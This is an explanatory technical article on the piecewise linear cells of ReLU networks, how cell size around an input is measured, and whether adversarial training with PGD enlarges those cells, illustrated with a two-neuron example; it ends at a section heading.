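# Local linearity of ReLU networks around data points, and how adversarial training enlarges linear cells

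## What does it mean that a ReLU network is piecewise linear?

A ReLU network is a neural network whose only nonlinear part is the rectified linear unit, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network divides its input space into flat-sided cells, and within each cell its output is a fixed matrix times the input, plus a constant (an affine function). How far does the cell around a particular input, such as a photograph to be classified, extend, and does training the network to withstand attacks enlarge it?

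Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) reported in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that adversarially trained networks are significantly more linear around data than normally trained ones. "More linear" can refer to several properties, and measuring one does not measure the others: the cell may be larger, the slope inside it may be smaller, so that the output hardly changes, or the slope may stay nearly the same across many small cells, so that the function is close to linear over a region much larger than any one of them.

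### From a neuron to a matrix product

A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, sums the products and adds a bias. The result is its pre-activation, $z$. The neuron then applies the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, so it is on if $z$ is positive and off if not. Papers differ on what to call a neuron at exactly $z=0$, but the function is the same either way. In *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) trace the ReLU to a 2000 paper by Hahnloser and colleagues and its first use in neural networks to Nair and Hinton in 2010, and call it the most common activation function today. Without a nonlinearity, the network would be a single affine map, however many layers it had.

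Write $h^0 = x$ for the input. Hidden layer $\ell$ computes

$$z^\ell = W^\ell h^{\ell-1} + b^\ell, \qquad h^\ell = \max(0, z^\ell),$$

where $W^\ell$ is the matrix of weights and $b^\ell$ the vector of biases. The last layer, $L$, has no ReLU: $f(x) = W^L h^{L-1} + b^L$. In a classifier these outputs are the logits, one score per class.

Now take one input and write down, for every hidden neuron, whether it is on or off. This list is the activation pattern. For that input, the ReLU does nothing more than multiply each entry of $z^\ell$ by one or by zero, so $h^\ell = \Phi^\ell z^\ell$, where $\Phi^\ell$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each neuron that is on and a zero for each that is off. $\Phi^\ell$ depends on the input only through the pattern. Hold the pattern fixed and every layer becomes a fixed matrix product plus a fixed vector, and a chain of those is again affine. Its slope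 is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs:

$$J(x) = W^L\, \Phi^{L-1}\, W^{L-1} \cdots \Phi^1\, W^1 .$$

A zero in some $\Phi^\ell$ removes every path through the corresponding neuron. The biases end up in a constant term, which also depends on the pattern, but that term cancels when one subtracts the outputs at two inputs with the same pattern. What remains is

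$$f(x') = f(x) + J(x)\,(x' - x).$$

This first-order Taylor expansion is only approximate for most $x'$, but it is exact when $x'$ has the same activation pattern as $x$, however far apart the two inputs are. The set of inputs that share the activation pattern of $x$ is called the cell of $x$.

A network with $m$ hidden neurons has $2^m$ conceivable activation patterns, but typically many of them occur for no input. For example, three neurons in a single layer with two-dimensional input divide the plane along three lines. This gives at most seven pieces, so at least one of the eight patterns never occurs.

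### A network with two neurons

Let the input be a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$, and let

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

At $x = (1, 0.4)$ the pre-activations are $0.4$ and $0.6$. Both neurons are on, so $f = 0.4 - 1.2 = -0.8$. Since $\Phi^1$ is the identity here, the Jacobian is the row $(1, -2)$ times the matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which gives the gradient $(-1, 3)$. The lines $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 0$ cross at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and divide the plane into four cells.

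| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | $f$ on the cell | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $-x_1 + 3x_2 - 1$ | $(-1, 3)$ |
| on | off | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| off | on | $-2x_1 + 2x_2$ | $(-2, 2)$ |
| off | off | $0$ | $(0, 0)$ |

Moving from $x$ to $(1.1, 0.5)$ keeps both neurons on, and the formula's prediction of $-0.8 - 0.1 + 0.3 = -0.6$ matches the network's output. Moving instead to $(0.6, 0.2)$ lowers $z_1$ to $-0.2$, which turns the first neuron off. The formula now predicts $-1.0$, while the true output is $-0.8$. The prediction is $0.2$ too low because the formula still includes $z_1 = -0.2$, which the ReLU sets to zero.

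The slope inside a cell can also change without changing the cell's size. In the example, multiplying both output weights by ten changes the gradient at $x$ to $(-10, 30)$ but leaves the two lines, and therefore all four cells, where they were. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) note in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that a stable gradient can be large or small. They wanted gradients to be stable over a wide neighbourhood, not necessarily small, because people use them to explain a network's predictions.

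Suppose the network is a classifier that predicts A when $f$ is negative and B when $f$ is positive. Its decision boundary, the set of inputs where the prediction changes, then includes a part of the line $-x_1 + 3x_2 = 1$ that runs through the interior of the cell of $x$. A cell boundary, by contrast, is where some hidden neuron switches on or off, and the prediction may well be the same on both sides of it.

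### Why cells are convex even though boundaries bend

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's boundary $z = 0$ is a hyperplane that divides the input space into two half-spaces, one where the neuron is on and one where it is off. Each cell is an intersection of these half-spaces.

The cells of a deep network are also convex, though this is less obvious because a second-layer neuron depends on the input through ReLUs that switch. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove it by induction over the layers in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. The induction assumes that the inputs sharing a given activation pattern in the first $\ell$ layers form a convex set. On that set, every pre-activation in layer $\ell + 1$ is an affine function of the input, because no ReLU in the earlier layers switches. Fixing the sign of each pre-activation therefore intersects the set with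 a half-space, which keeps it convex. So every cell is a convex polytope (strictly a polyhedron, since it may be unbounded, as all four cells in the example are). The proof also covers other piecewise linear activations, such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs.

There is one half-space for each hidden neuron, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) sets out, and Lee and colleagues show how to write all of them down from information at $x$ alone. Neuron $j$ has some pre-activation $z_j(x)$ and some gradient $\nabla z_j(x)$ with respect to the input, and its constraint on a new input $x'$ is that

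$$z_j(x) + \nabla z_j(x) \cdot (x' - x)$$

must keep the sign of $z_j(x)$. From these constraints one can compute distances to the cell's boundary. Convexity brings another convenience: if $x'$ has the same pattern as $x$, then so does every point on the straight line between them, and the network is affine along the whole segment. Comparing the two endpoints is enough.

In the input space, however, the boundary of a deeper neuron is bent. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness of ReLU* (2020) defines it as the preimage of a flat hyperplane in the space of the previous layer's outputs. The map from the input to that space is only piecewise affine, so the preimage has a kink wherever the map changes pieces. Suppose we add a third neuron on top of the example, with pre-activation $z_3 = f - 0.5$. Where the first two neurons are both on, its boundary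 is the line $-x_1 + 3x_2 = 1.5$. Where only the first is on, its boundary is $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$. The two pieces meet at $(0.75, 0.75)$, on the second neuron's boundary $z_2 = 0$, where the slope changes from $-1$ to $1/3$ from left to right.

The set of inputs below this kinked line, where the third neuron is off, is not convex, but the line $z_2 = 0$ passes through the corner and splits the set into convex cells. Hanin and Rolnick show that, except for a measure-zero set of weights, a neuron's boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Where both lower neurons are off, $z_3$ is constant at $-0.5$, so the third neuron's boundary does not enter that cell. In larger networks too, deeper neurons cannot divide a region where an entire layer is off. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that the output layer adds no boundaries because it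 has no activation function.

### Cells and linear regions

A ReLU network may compute the same affine function on two neighbouring cells. A linear region is a maximal connected set on which the network computes one affine function, so it can contain several cells. In the two-neuron example, the four functions all differ, so there are four cells and four linear regions. If the second neuron's output weight is set to zero, there are still four cells but only two linear regions.

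Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in common use and lists small errors that the confusion has caused in published work. Hanin and Rolnick call a cell an "activation region", while Lee and colleagues and Huchette and colleagues call it a "linear region". Lee and colleagues use "complete linear region" for the larger object.

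Stargalla and colleagues also give a small network in which the difference matters. It has six hidden neurons in two layers and computes $\max(-x_2, \min(0, -x_1))$. Seven activation patterns occur, but two of them belong to half-lines, which have no area, so five proper cells remain. The network computes $-x_2$ on three of these cells, which together form one linear region consisting of the half-plane $x_2 < 0$ and the adjoining wedge $0 \le x_2 < x_1$. The endpoint check fails for this region because it is not convex, so the segment between two of its points can leave it.

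A ball that fits inside a cell also fits inside the surrounding linear region, but the region may extend further. Sizes measured on cells are therefore lower bounds on how far the network is exactly affine. These bounds are usually exact. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, except for a set of weights of measure zero, any two cells have different gradients, provided that every layer has at least one active neuron in each cell. But the theorem gives no lower limit on the difference, so two adjacent cells still count as separate if their gradients agree to six decimal places.

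### Layers and activations that complicate the picture

Real image classifiers contain more than weight matrices and ReLUs, but much of what they add keeps the network piecewise linear. Roth and colleagues point out that a convolution is a matrix multiplication when its weights are arranged suitably. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) notes that residual layers and skip connections, which carry a layer's output past some later layers, also preserve piecewise linearity. These add no boundaries between linear regions, though a skip connection adds terms to the Jacobian.

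A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several values, which keeps the network piecewise linear but adds boundaries that the ReLU pattern does not record. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) writes the two-value case as a piecewise linear function whose boundary is where the two values are equal. Two inputs can have the same ReLU pattern but different largest entries in a pooling window, and then the Jacobian formula does not carry over from one to the other. Keeping the same entry largest in a window of $N$ values takes $N-1$ constraints, so a two-by-two window adds three. Some of these constraints have no effect on the output. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) observes that when a ReLU follows the pooling, the largest entry can change while the maximum is below zero, and the output stays zero.

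During training, batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values using the mean and spread of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Even with those other images held fixed, the output is not a piecewise linear function of the image. At test time the mean and spread are fixed numbers, so batch normalisation is an affine map that one can fold into the neighbouring weights. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2023) therefore lists batch normalisation among the piecewise linear components only "once the model is trained".

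A statement that "the network is linear here" is about the logits, and the training loss can still curve inside a cell. Classifiers usually turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum. The training loss is a logarithm of the result. Neither step is piecewise linear. Huchette and colleagues explain that the decision regions are still unions of polytopes, because the largest logit always gets the largest probability. If A is the correct answer for the example input, the usual loss is $\log(1 + e^f)$, whose gradient is $\nabla f$ times $1/(1 + e^{-f})$. That factor is $0.31$ at $(1, 0.4)$ and $0.35$ at $(1.1, 0.5)$, so the gradient of the loss differs between the two points even though they lie in one cell and share one Jacobian.

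Networks with smooth activation functions have no linear cells. GELU, which is common in transformers, multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Its slope changes continuously, so a GELU neuron is not exactly affine in any neighbourhood. Cell size is therefore undefined for such a network, but we can still measure how close to linear the network is around an input.

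### Perturbations, attacks and adversarial training

Distance from an input is measured by the norm of the perturbation $\delta$, the vector added to the input. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $0.1$ allows every pixel value to change by up to $0.1$ at once. The two norms can differ greatly in high dimension, so a radius means little unless the norm is given. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and a perturbation that changes each of them by $\varepsilon$ has $\ell_\infty$ norm $\varepsilon$ but $\ell_2$ norm of about $55\varepsilon$.

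An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Networks that stay accurate under random noise of some size can fail badly under a chosen perturbation of the same size, because the direction of the change matters. In the small example, the answer at $x = (1, 0.4)$ is A. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $0.25$, an attacker who lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ by the full amount reaches $(0.75, 0.65)$, where $f = 0.2$ and the answer is B. At the other three corners of the permitted square, the answer is still A. Both neurons stay on along the path from $x$ to $(0.75, 0.65)$, so this attack never leaves the cell.

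That attack moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, which is to say along the sign of the loss gradient. It goes by the name of the fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, rely on a stronger version with many small steps, projected gradient descent or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

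Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the network's weights and biases, $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point within it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Roth and colleagues call this procedure projected gradient ascent, because it increases the loss, and give the step for any $\ell_p$ norm. For $\ell_2$, the step uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign. Recomputing the gradient at every step helps because the gradient changes slightly within a cell and abruptly at a cell boundary.

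Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the resulting inputs. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs. If the true inner maximum is small for an input, no permitted perturbation of it can produce a high loss. But PGD finds only a high loss and can't guarantee that it is the highest. The evidence that it comes close is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and the final losses clustered tightly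 with no extreme outliers. They concede that isolated higher peaks could exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

Roth and colleagues use a slightly different objective. They add a multiple $\lambda$ of the worst-case loss to the loss on the clean input, and they let the attacker maximise a different loss from the one the classifier minimises. Neither objective has a term for activation patterns or cell boundaries, so if adversarial training enlarges cells, it does so as a by-product of minimising the loss.

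## How is the size of a linear cell around an input measured?

Testing whether adversarial training enlarges cells requires a measure of cell size, and there is no single natural choice. Volume is unsuitable because a cell can have infinite volume and still have a wall close to the input. All four cells in the two-neuron example are unbounded, yet the cell of $x = (1, 0.4)$ has a wall less than 0.3 away from $x$. Researchers therefore measure the distance from the input to the edge of its cell, count the neurons that switch when the input moves, or check how far the output differs from the affine prediction. On the same network, these numbers can differ by large factors, mostly because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

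### The inscribed radius

The inscribed radius is the radius of the largest ball that is centred on the input and lies inside its cell. In the $\ell_p$ norm it equals

$$r_p(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

where $j$ runs over all hidden neurons. The norm in the denominator is the dual norm, which is the most that a perturbation of $\ell_p$ size 1 can change an affine function with that gradient. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, because an attacker who may shift every coordinate by 1 gains the absolute value of each gradient entry. Lee and colleagues derive the formula for $\ell_2$, and *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* proves it for every $\ell_p$ norm.

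In the running example, the pre-activations at $x = (1, 0.4)$ are 0.4 and 0.6, with gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both gradients have $\ell_2$ norm $\sqrt2$, so the ratios are 0.283 and 0.424, and the $\ell_2$ radius is 0.283. Both have $\ell_1$ norm 2, so the ratios are 0.2 and 0.3, and the $\ell_\infty$ radius is 0.2.

With one hidden layer, this is the standard formula for the distance from a point to a hyperplane. With more layers, the minimum is still provably exact, even though the boundary of a deeper neuron bends and the formula treats it as a flat hyperplane extrapolated from the gradient at $x$.

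Take any $x'$ closer to $x$ than $r = r_p(x)$. Hölder's inequality gives

$$|\nabla z_j(x) \cdot (x' - x)| \le \|\nabla z_j(x)\|_q\, \|x' - x\|_p < |z_j(x)|.$$

A point $x'$ lies in the linear cell around $x$ if $z_j(x) + \nabla z_j(x) \cdot (x' - x)$ has the same sign as $z_j(x)$ for every neuron $j$. These half-space constraints define the cell in deep networks too.

No larger ball fits. Let $k$ be the neuron with the smallest ratio. Some direction $v$ of $\ell_p$ size 1 turns Hölder's inequality into an equality, so moving along $v$ brings $z_k$ towards zero at the full rate $\|\nabla z_k(x)\|_q$. If a ball larger than $r$ lay inside the cell, $z_k$ would be affine on it and would change sign along $v$ just past distance $r$. That contradicts the constant pattern. (A neuron whose gradient is zero at $x$ can't switch inside the cell, and its ratio counts as infinite.)

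The proof covers only the smallest ratio. Any other neuron's ratio may differ from the distance to its boundary. For example, at the input $(0.7, 0.6)$, the third neuron from the previous section, with pre-activation $z_3 = f - 0.5$, has a ratio of 0.126, and the formula places its boundary at $(0.66, 0.72)$. But the second neuron turns off on the way to that point, so $z_3$ is $-0.12$ there instead of zero. The true boundary is at distance 0.158. The radius is unaffected because the second neuron's ratio, 0.071, is smaller. A histogram of the ratios over all neurons is therefore not a histogram of distances.

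One forward pass gives every $z_j(x)$, but the gradients take more computation, and back-propagating separately from each hidden neuron is impractical in a large network. Lee and colleagues instead freeze every ReLU in its state at $x$, which gives an affine network with the same gradients. The derivative of each $z_j$ along an input axis is then its value in the frozen network at a unit step along that axis minus its value at the zero input. Computing all the gradients therefore takes about one forward pass per input dimension, or roughly 3,000 for a CIFAR-10 image, and these passes can run in parallel. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* describes the extra work as a small overhead on a single forward pass. That seems optimistic, since the work involves multiplying matrices with one column per input dimension.

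The radius is the distance to the nearest neuron boundary, so one close boundary makes it small even if all the others are far away. That boundary may lie outside the valid range of pixel values, which the formula doesn't take into account. In a network with max-pooling, the minimum must also include the pooling constraints, or the radius is too large. A boundary where the slope barely changes limits the radius as much as one where the slope reverses.

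*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* uses the radius to certify predictions by comparing it with the distance to the decision boundary of the affine function that holds in the cell. If the decision boundary is closer, its distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. In the example, that distance is $0.8/\sqrt{10} = 0.253$ in $\ell_2$, less than the radius of 0.283, so no $\ell_2$ perturbation smaller than 0.253 can turn A into B. If the cell boundary is closer, the radius is only a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful attack, and this bound may be very loose.

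### The exit distance along one direction

Often the question is how far one can go from $x$ in a particular direction $u$ before leaving the cell. A neuron's pre-activation changes along $u$ at the rate $\nabla z_j(x) \cdot u$, so the exit distance is

$$t(u) = \min_j \left\{ \frac{-z_j(x)}{\nabla z_j(x) \cdot u} \;:\; \frac{-z_j(x)}{\nabla z_j(x) \cdot u} > 0 \right\}.$$

Neurons whose pre-activations move away from zero give negative values, which are ignored. In the example, both pre-activations fall at rate 1 along $(-1, 0)$ and reach zero at distances 0.4 and 0.6, so the exit distance is 0.4. Along $(1, 0)$ both rise, so the exit distance is infinite. The inscribed $\ell_2$ radius is the smallest exit distance over all directions of length 1.

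This takes far less computation than the radius, because it needs each neuron's rate of change along one line instead of its whole gradient. A single forward pass that carries derivatives along with values is enough. Lee and colleagues use a binary search, which needs no derivatives. They repeatedly check whether $x + tu$ has the same pattern as $x$ and halve the interval, which works because the cell is convex.

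The search extends to an entire $\ell_1$ ball, which has only $2D$ corners in $D$ dimensions. If every corner has the same activation pattern as $x$, so does every point in the ball. An $\ell_\infty$ ball has $2^D$ corners, too many to check individually, but the dual-norm formula gives the $\ell_\infty$ radius without checking any of them.

### Random and adversarial directions

Random noise is a poor way to find the nearest boundary of a linear cell, although it is the easiest perturbation to generate. If a flat boundary lies at perpendicular distance $d$ from $x$ and has unit normal $w$, the distance to it along a unit direction $u$ is $d / |w \cdot u|$. When $u$ is random in $n$ dimensions, the squares of its coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same average, which must be $1/n$. Since no direction is special, $(w \cdot u)^2$ also averages $1/n$. A typical $|w \cdot u|$ is therefore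 about $1/\sqrt n$, and the distance to the boundary along $u$ is about $d\sqrt n$.

For a CIFAR-10 image, $n$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt n$ is about 55, so a wall 0.1 away along its perpendicular is typically more than 5 away along a random direction that reaches it. Half of all directions lead away from the wall and never reach it. Among the rest, the median distance to the wall is about 82 times the perpendicular distance, but the mean is infinite because directions almost parallel to the wall meet it arbitrarily far away. The median is therefore a better summary of exit distances over random directions than the mean.

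The factor of 55 holds for a single boundary, but a random line leaves the cell at the first boundary it meets. If 100,000 boundaries with unrelated orientations all lay at the same perpendicular distance $d$, the best aligned would have $w \cdot u$ about 4.4 times the typical size, so a random line would exit after about $13d$ instead of $55d$. Real boundaries lie at many distances and have related orientations, so neither factor can be used to convert a random exit distance into an inscribed radius.

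An adversarial direction does not necessarily lead to the nearest wall, because an attacker looks for the worst case for the loss. The gradient of the loss combines the contributions of all active neurons, each weighted by its effect on the output. The nearest wall depends on a single neuron that is close to zero, and that neuron may have little influence on the output.

In the example, the direction in which the loss rises fastest does not lead to the nearest wall. With $\ell_2$ perturbations, the nearest wall is at distance 0.283 in the direction $(-1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The loss rises fastest along $(-1, 3)/\sqrt{10}$, which increases $z_1$ and so leads away from that wall. This path leaves the cell only at distance 0.474, when the second neuron turns off. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the attack along $(-1, 1)$ leaves $z_1$ unchanged and exits the cell at 0.3, while the nearest wall is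 at 0.2.

### The share of neurons that keep their state

Roth and colleagues estimate cell size without computing a distance. They take an input $x$, add a noise vector $z$ of magnitude $\varepsilon$, and compare the two activation patterns:

$$\frac{1}{m}\, \big|\{\, j : \text{neuron } j \text{ has the same state at } x \text{ and } x + z \,\}\big|,$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons. (They write this as an intersection of the patterns. Taken literally, an intersection would count only the neurons that are on at both inputs, and an input would then fail to match itself completely.) They plot the fraction against $\varepsilon$ and infer the average size of the cells from the curve. Each point on it costs two forward passes.

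The inference is indirect, because the input leaves its cell as soon as one neuron switches. If 99% of 100,000 neurons agree, the other 1,000 must each have crossed zero somewhere on the straight line segment between the two inputs, so the segment meets at least 1,000 cell boundaries. The two inputs share a cell only if all 100,000 neurons agree, and a reader can't distinguish 99.999% from 100% on a plot by eye.

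The fraction reflects how densely the boundaries lie along the segment. If 1,000 crossings were spread evenly over a distance $t$, the first would come at about $t/1000$. So if two networks have the same architecture and one keeps a higher fraction of its neurons unchanged at the same noise level, its boundaries probably lie further apart along such segments. But the spacing near $x$ may differ from the average over the whole segment. A neuron in a deeper layer can also switch and switch back, and still count as unchanged.

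Neurons that never switch inflate the fraction of unchanged neurons. In the two-neuron example, moving from $(1, 0.4)$ to $(0.6, 0.2)$ turns one neuron off, so the fraction is 50%. Adding 98 neurons that are off for every input raises it to 99%, although the function and the position of every wall stay the same. A comparison between networks is therefore safer when it also reports how many neurons are permanently on or off. In a convolutional network, the early layers usually contain most of the neurons and dominate the average.

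### Deviation from linearity

One can also leave the cells aside and ask how good the affine prediction is. Roth and colleagues compute

$$\big\| \phi^{L-1}(x+z) - \big(\phi^{L-1}(x) + J_{\phi^{L-1}}(x)\, z\big) \big\|_2,$$

where $\phi^{L-1}$ is the output of the last hidden layer and $J_{\phi^{L-1}}$ is the Jacobian of that layer's output. They increase the length of $z$ along random and adversarial directions. The deviation is zero as long as $x + z$ stays in the cell. Beyond it, the deviation depends on how much the slope changes at each wall, which no count of switched neurons captures.

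The adversarial direction is their proxy for the direction in which the linear approximation is worst, but the two may differ. In the small example, a step of length 0.4 along the $\ell_2$ adversarial direction stays inside the cell, so the deviation is zero, while a step of the same length along $(-1, -1)/\sqrt2$ gives a deviation of 0.17. A low curve in the adversarial direction is therefore good evidence about the perturbations an attacker would choose, but weaker evidence about the whole ball.

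The deviation is also an absolute number, in the units of the layer's output. Dividing the final hidden layer's weights and biases by ten divides its deviation by ten without moving any cell wall. A network can therefore appear more linear because its outputs change less. Dividing the deviation by the size of the predicted or actual change helps distinguish a small slope from a constant one. In the move from $(1, 0.4)$ to $(0.6, 0.2)$, the predicted change in $f$ is $-0.2$ and the actual change is zero, so the error of 0.2 is as large as the predicted change.

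Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search for the worst deviation directly. They work with the loss $\ell$ instead of a layer's output:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big| \ell(x + \delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x) \big|.$$

They estimate the maximum by running 50 steps of PGD on this gap rather than on the loss. The search may miss the true maximum, so the result is a lower bound.

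$\gamma$ matters for robustness because, by the triangle inequality, no permitted $\delta$ can change the loss by more than $|\delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$. If the gradient and $\gamma$ are both small, the loss is nearly constant for every permitted $\delta$. The bound also holds for smooth networks, which have no linear cells. Qin and colleagues used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, in the networks they trained with a penalty on $\gamma$.

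But $\gamma$ is an unreliable measure of cell size. It can be positive where the logits are exactly affine, because the loss curves even inside one cell. Between $(1, 0.4)$ and $(1.1, 0.5)$, for example, the loss rises by 0.0664, while the linear approximation from its gradient gives 0.0620. Conversely, if a classifier is so confident that its loss is close to zero throughout the budget, $\gamma$ is tiny no matter how many walls the budget contains or how much the logits bend.

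A cheaper version, the local linearity error of Rocamora and colleagues (2024), requires neither a search nor an input gradient. *SORA* (2026) sets out the formula. Draw two points $x_a$ and $x_b$ at random from the cube of half-width $\varepsilon$ around $x$, draw $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and let $x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$. The error is

$$\big| \ell(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a) - \alpha\,\ell(x_b) \big|^2,$$

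which takes three forward passes. It is zero whenever the loss is affine along the segment from $x_a$ to $x_b$.

That segment almost never goes near $x$. For a CIFAR-10 image, two random points in the cube are about $45\varepsilon$ apart in $\ell_2$ distance, and the segment between them typically passes $x$ at a distance of about $23\varepsilon$. So the error measures how much the loss bends around $x$, but not how well the gradient at $x$ approximates the loss there, which $\gamma$ does measure. Because the points are random, a few directions in which the loss bends sharply may hardly affect the average.

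### Counting the walls along a path or in a ball

An older approach counts how often neurons switch on or off, at first along paths through input space. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, follow a method of Raghu and colleagues. They place $k$ equally spaced points on a closed path, record the activation pattern at each, and add up the number of neurons that differ between neighbouring points. They make some paths by shifting an image sideways, which keeps the points close to realistic images. Other paths are ellipses, either through three training images or at random locations where real images are unlikely. If the points are too far apart, a neuron can switch twice between two neighbouring points, and the count misses both switches.

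The count weights every switch equally. Novak and colleagues compare it to curvature, which for a piecewise linear function is a sum of the changes in slope at the walls between regions. They concede that the comparison is only qualitative, and they count switches partly because finding the slope along a densely sampled path takes a lot of computation. They report the size of the Jacobian separately, which separates the slope within a region from how often the region changes.

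*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites work from 2022 that found many regions of trained networks to be locally redundant, meaning that neighbouring regions have similar affine functions. A network can therefore have many regions and still compute a nearly linear function.

Counting the exact number of linear regions in a ball is usually infeasible, but an upper bound can be computed. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, bound how far each neuron's pre-activation can move when the input moves by at most $r$. If that bound is smaller than the pre-activation's absolute value at the centre, the neuron cannot switch anywhere in the ball. If the bound rules out a switch for all but $C$ neurons, the ball meets at most $2^C$ regions. For $s$ layers of $m$ neurons, the calculation takes on the order of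 $m^2 s$ operations.

In the example, a ball of radius 0.25 around $x$ has $C = 0$, which certifies that it lies in one cell. At radius 0.4, only the first neuron can switch, and the bound of two cells is correct. At radius 0.5, both neurons can switch, so the bound is four, but the ball meets only three cells because the two walls cross outside it, 0.51 away from $x$. In deep networks, the gap between the bound and the true count widens quickly, since each layer's worst case feeds into the next and every additional uncertain neuron doubles the bound. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels, using a small radius at which they consider it tight.

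### Local complexity

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, used an approximation instead of bounds, which runs on larger networks. They choose $P$ random orthogonal directions and step a distance $r$ from $x$ both ways along each, which gives a frame of $2P$ points around $x$. They pass these points through the network and count the neurons in each layer whose pre-activation is positive at some points and negative at others. They call this count local complexity. They usually set $P = 25$ and $r = 0.005$, and the computation for a ResNet18 on ImageNet took about 28 seconds of GPU time per 1,000 images.

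In the first layer the count is exact for the shape that the frame spans, because a hyperplane that cuts through this convex shape must have corners on both sides. In later layers the count is approximate, because the ReLU folds the shape and the method replaces the folded shape with the one spanned by the images of the corners. The error grows with the size of the frame. In a convolutional network that Humayun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the distortion grew almost exponentially with depth at large $r$ and stayed low for $r$ up to 0.014. They also compared their count with exact region counts for a small network at 20 points during training, using 500 images and a radius of 0.001. The two counts rose and fell together, which supports using the measure to track trends but doesn't show how to convert a count into a cell size.

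Local complexity also counts only walls much closer to $x$ than $r$. By the $\sqrt n$ argument, each of the 25 directions has only a small component perpendicular to any given wall. For a CIFAR-10 image, the largest of these components is typically about $1/25$, so a wall is counted only if its perpendicular distance from $x$ is below about $r/25$, or 0.0002 at the usual setting. A count of zero is therefore no evidence that the inscribed radius exceeds $r$.

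Other papers use the same name for different quantities. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) bases its version on the distance from a layer's input to that layer's hyperplanes, with larger distances meaning lower complexity. The distance for one neuron is $|z_j|$ divided by the norm of the neuron's weights, not by the norm of its gradient with respect to the image. For the third neuron of the example, at $x = (1, 0.4)$, this distance is 0.58, whereas the ratio in input space is 0.41. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten raises the distance to 5.8, though neither the function nor any cell changes. These distances can therefore be compared safely between networks only if their layers have comparable scales.

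### Exact two-dimensional slices

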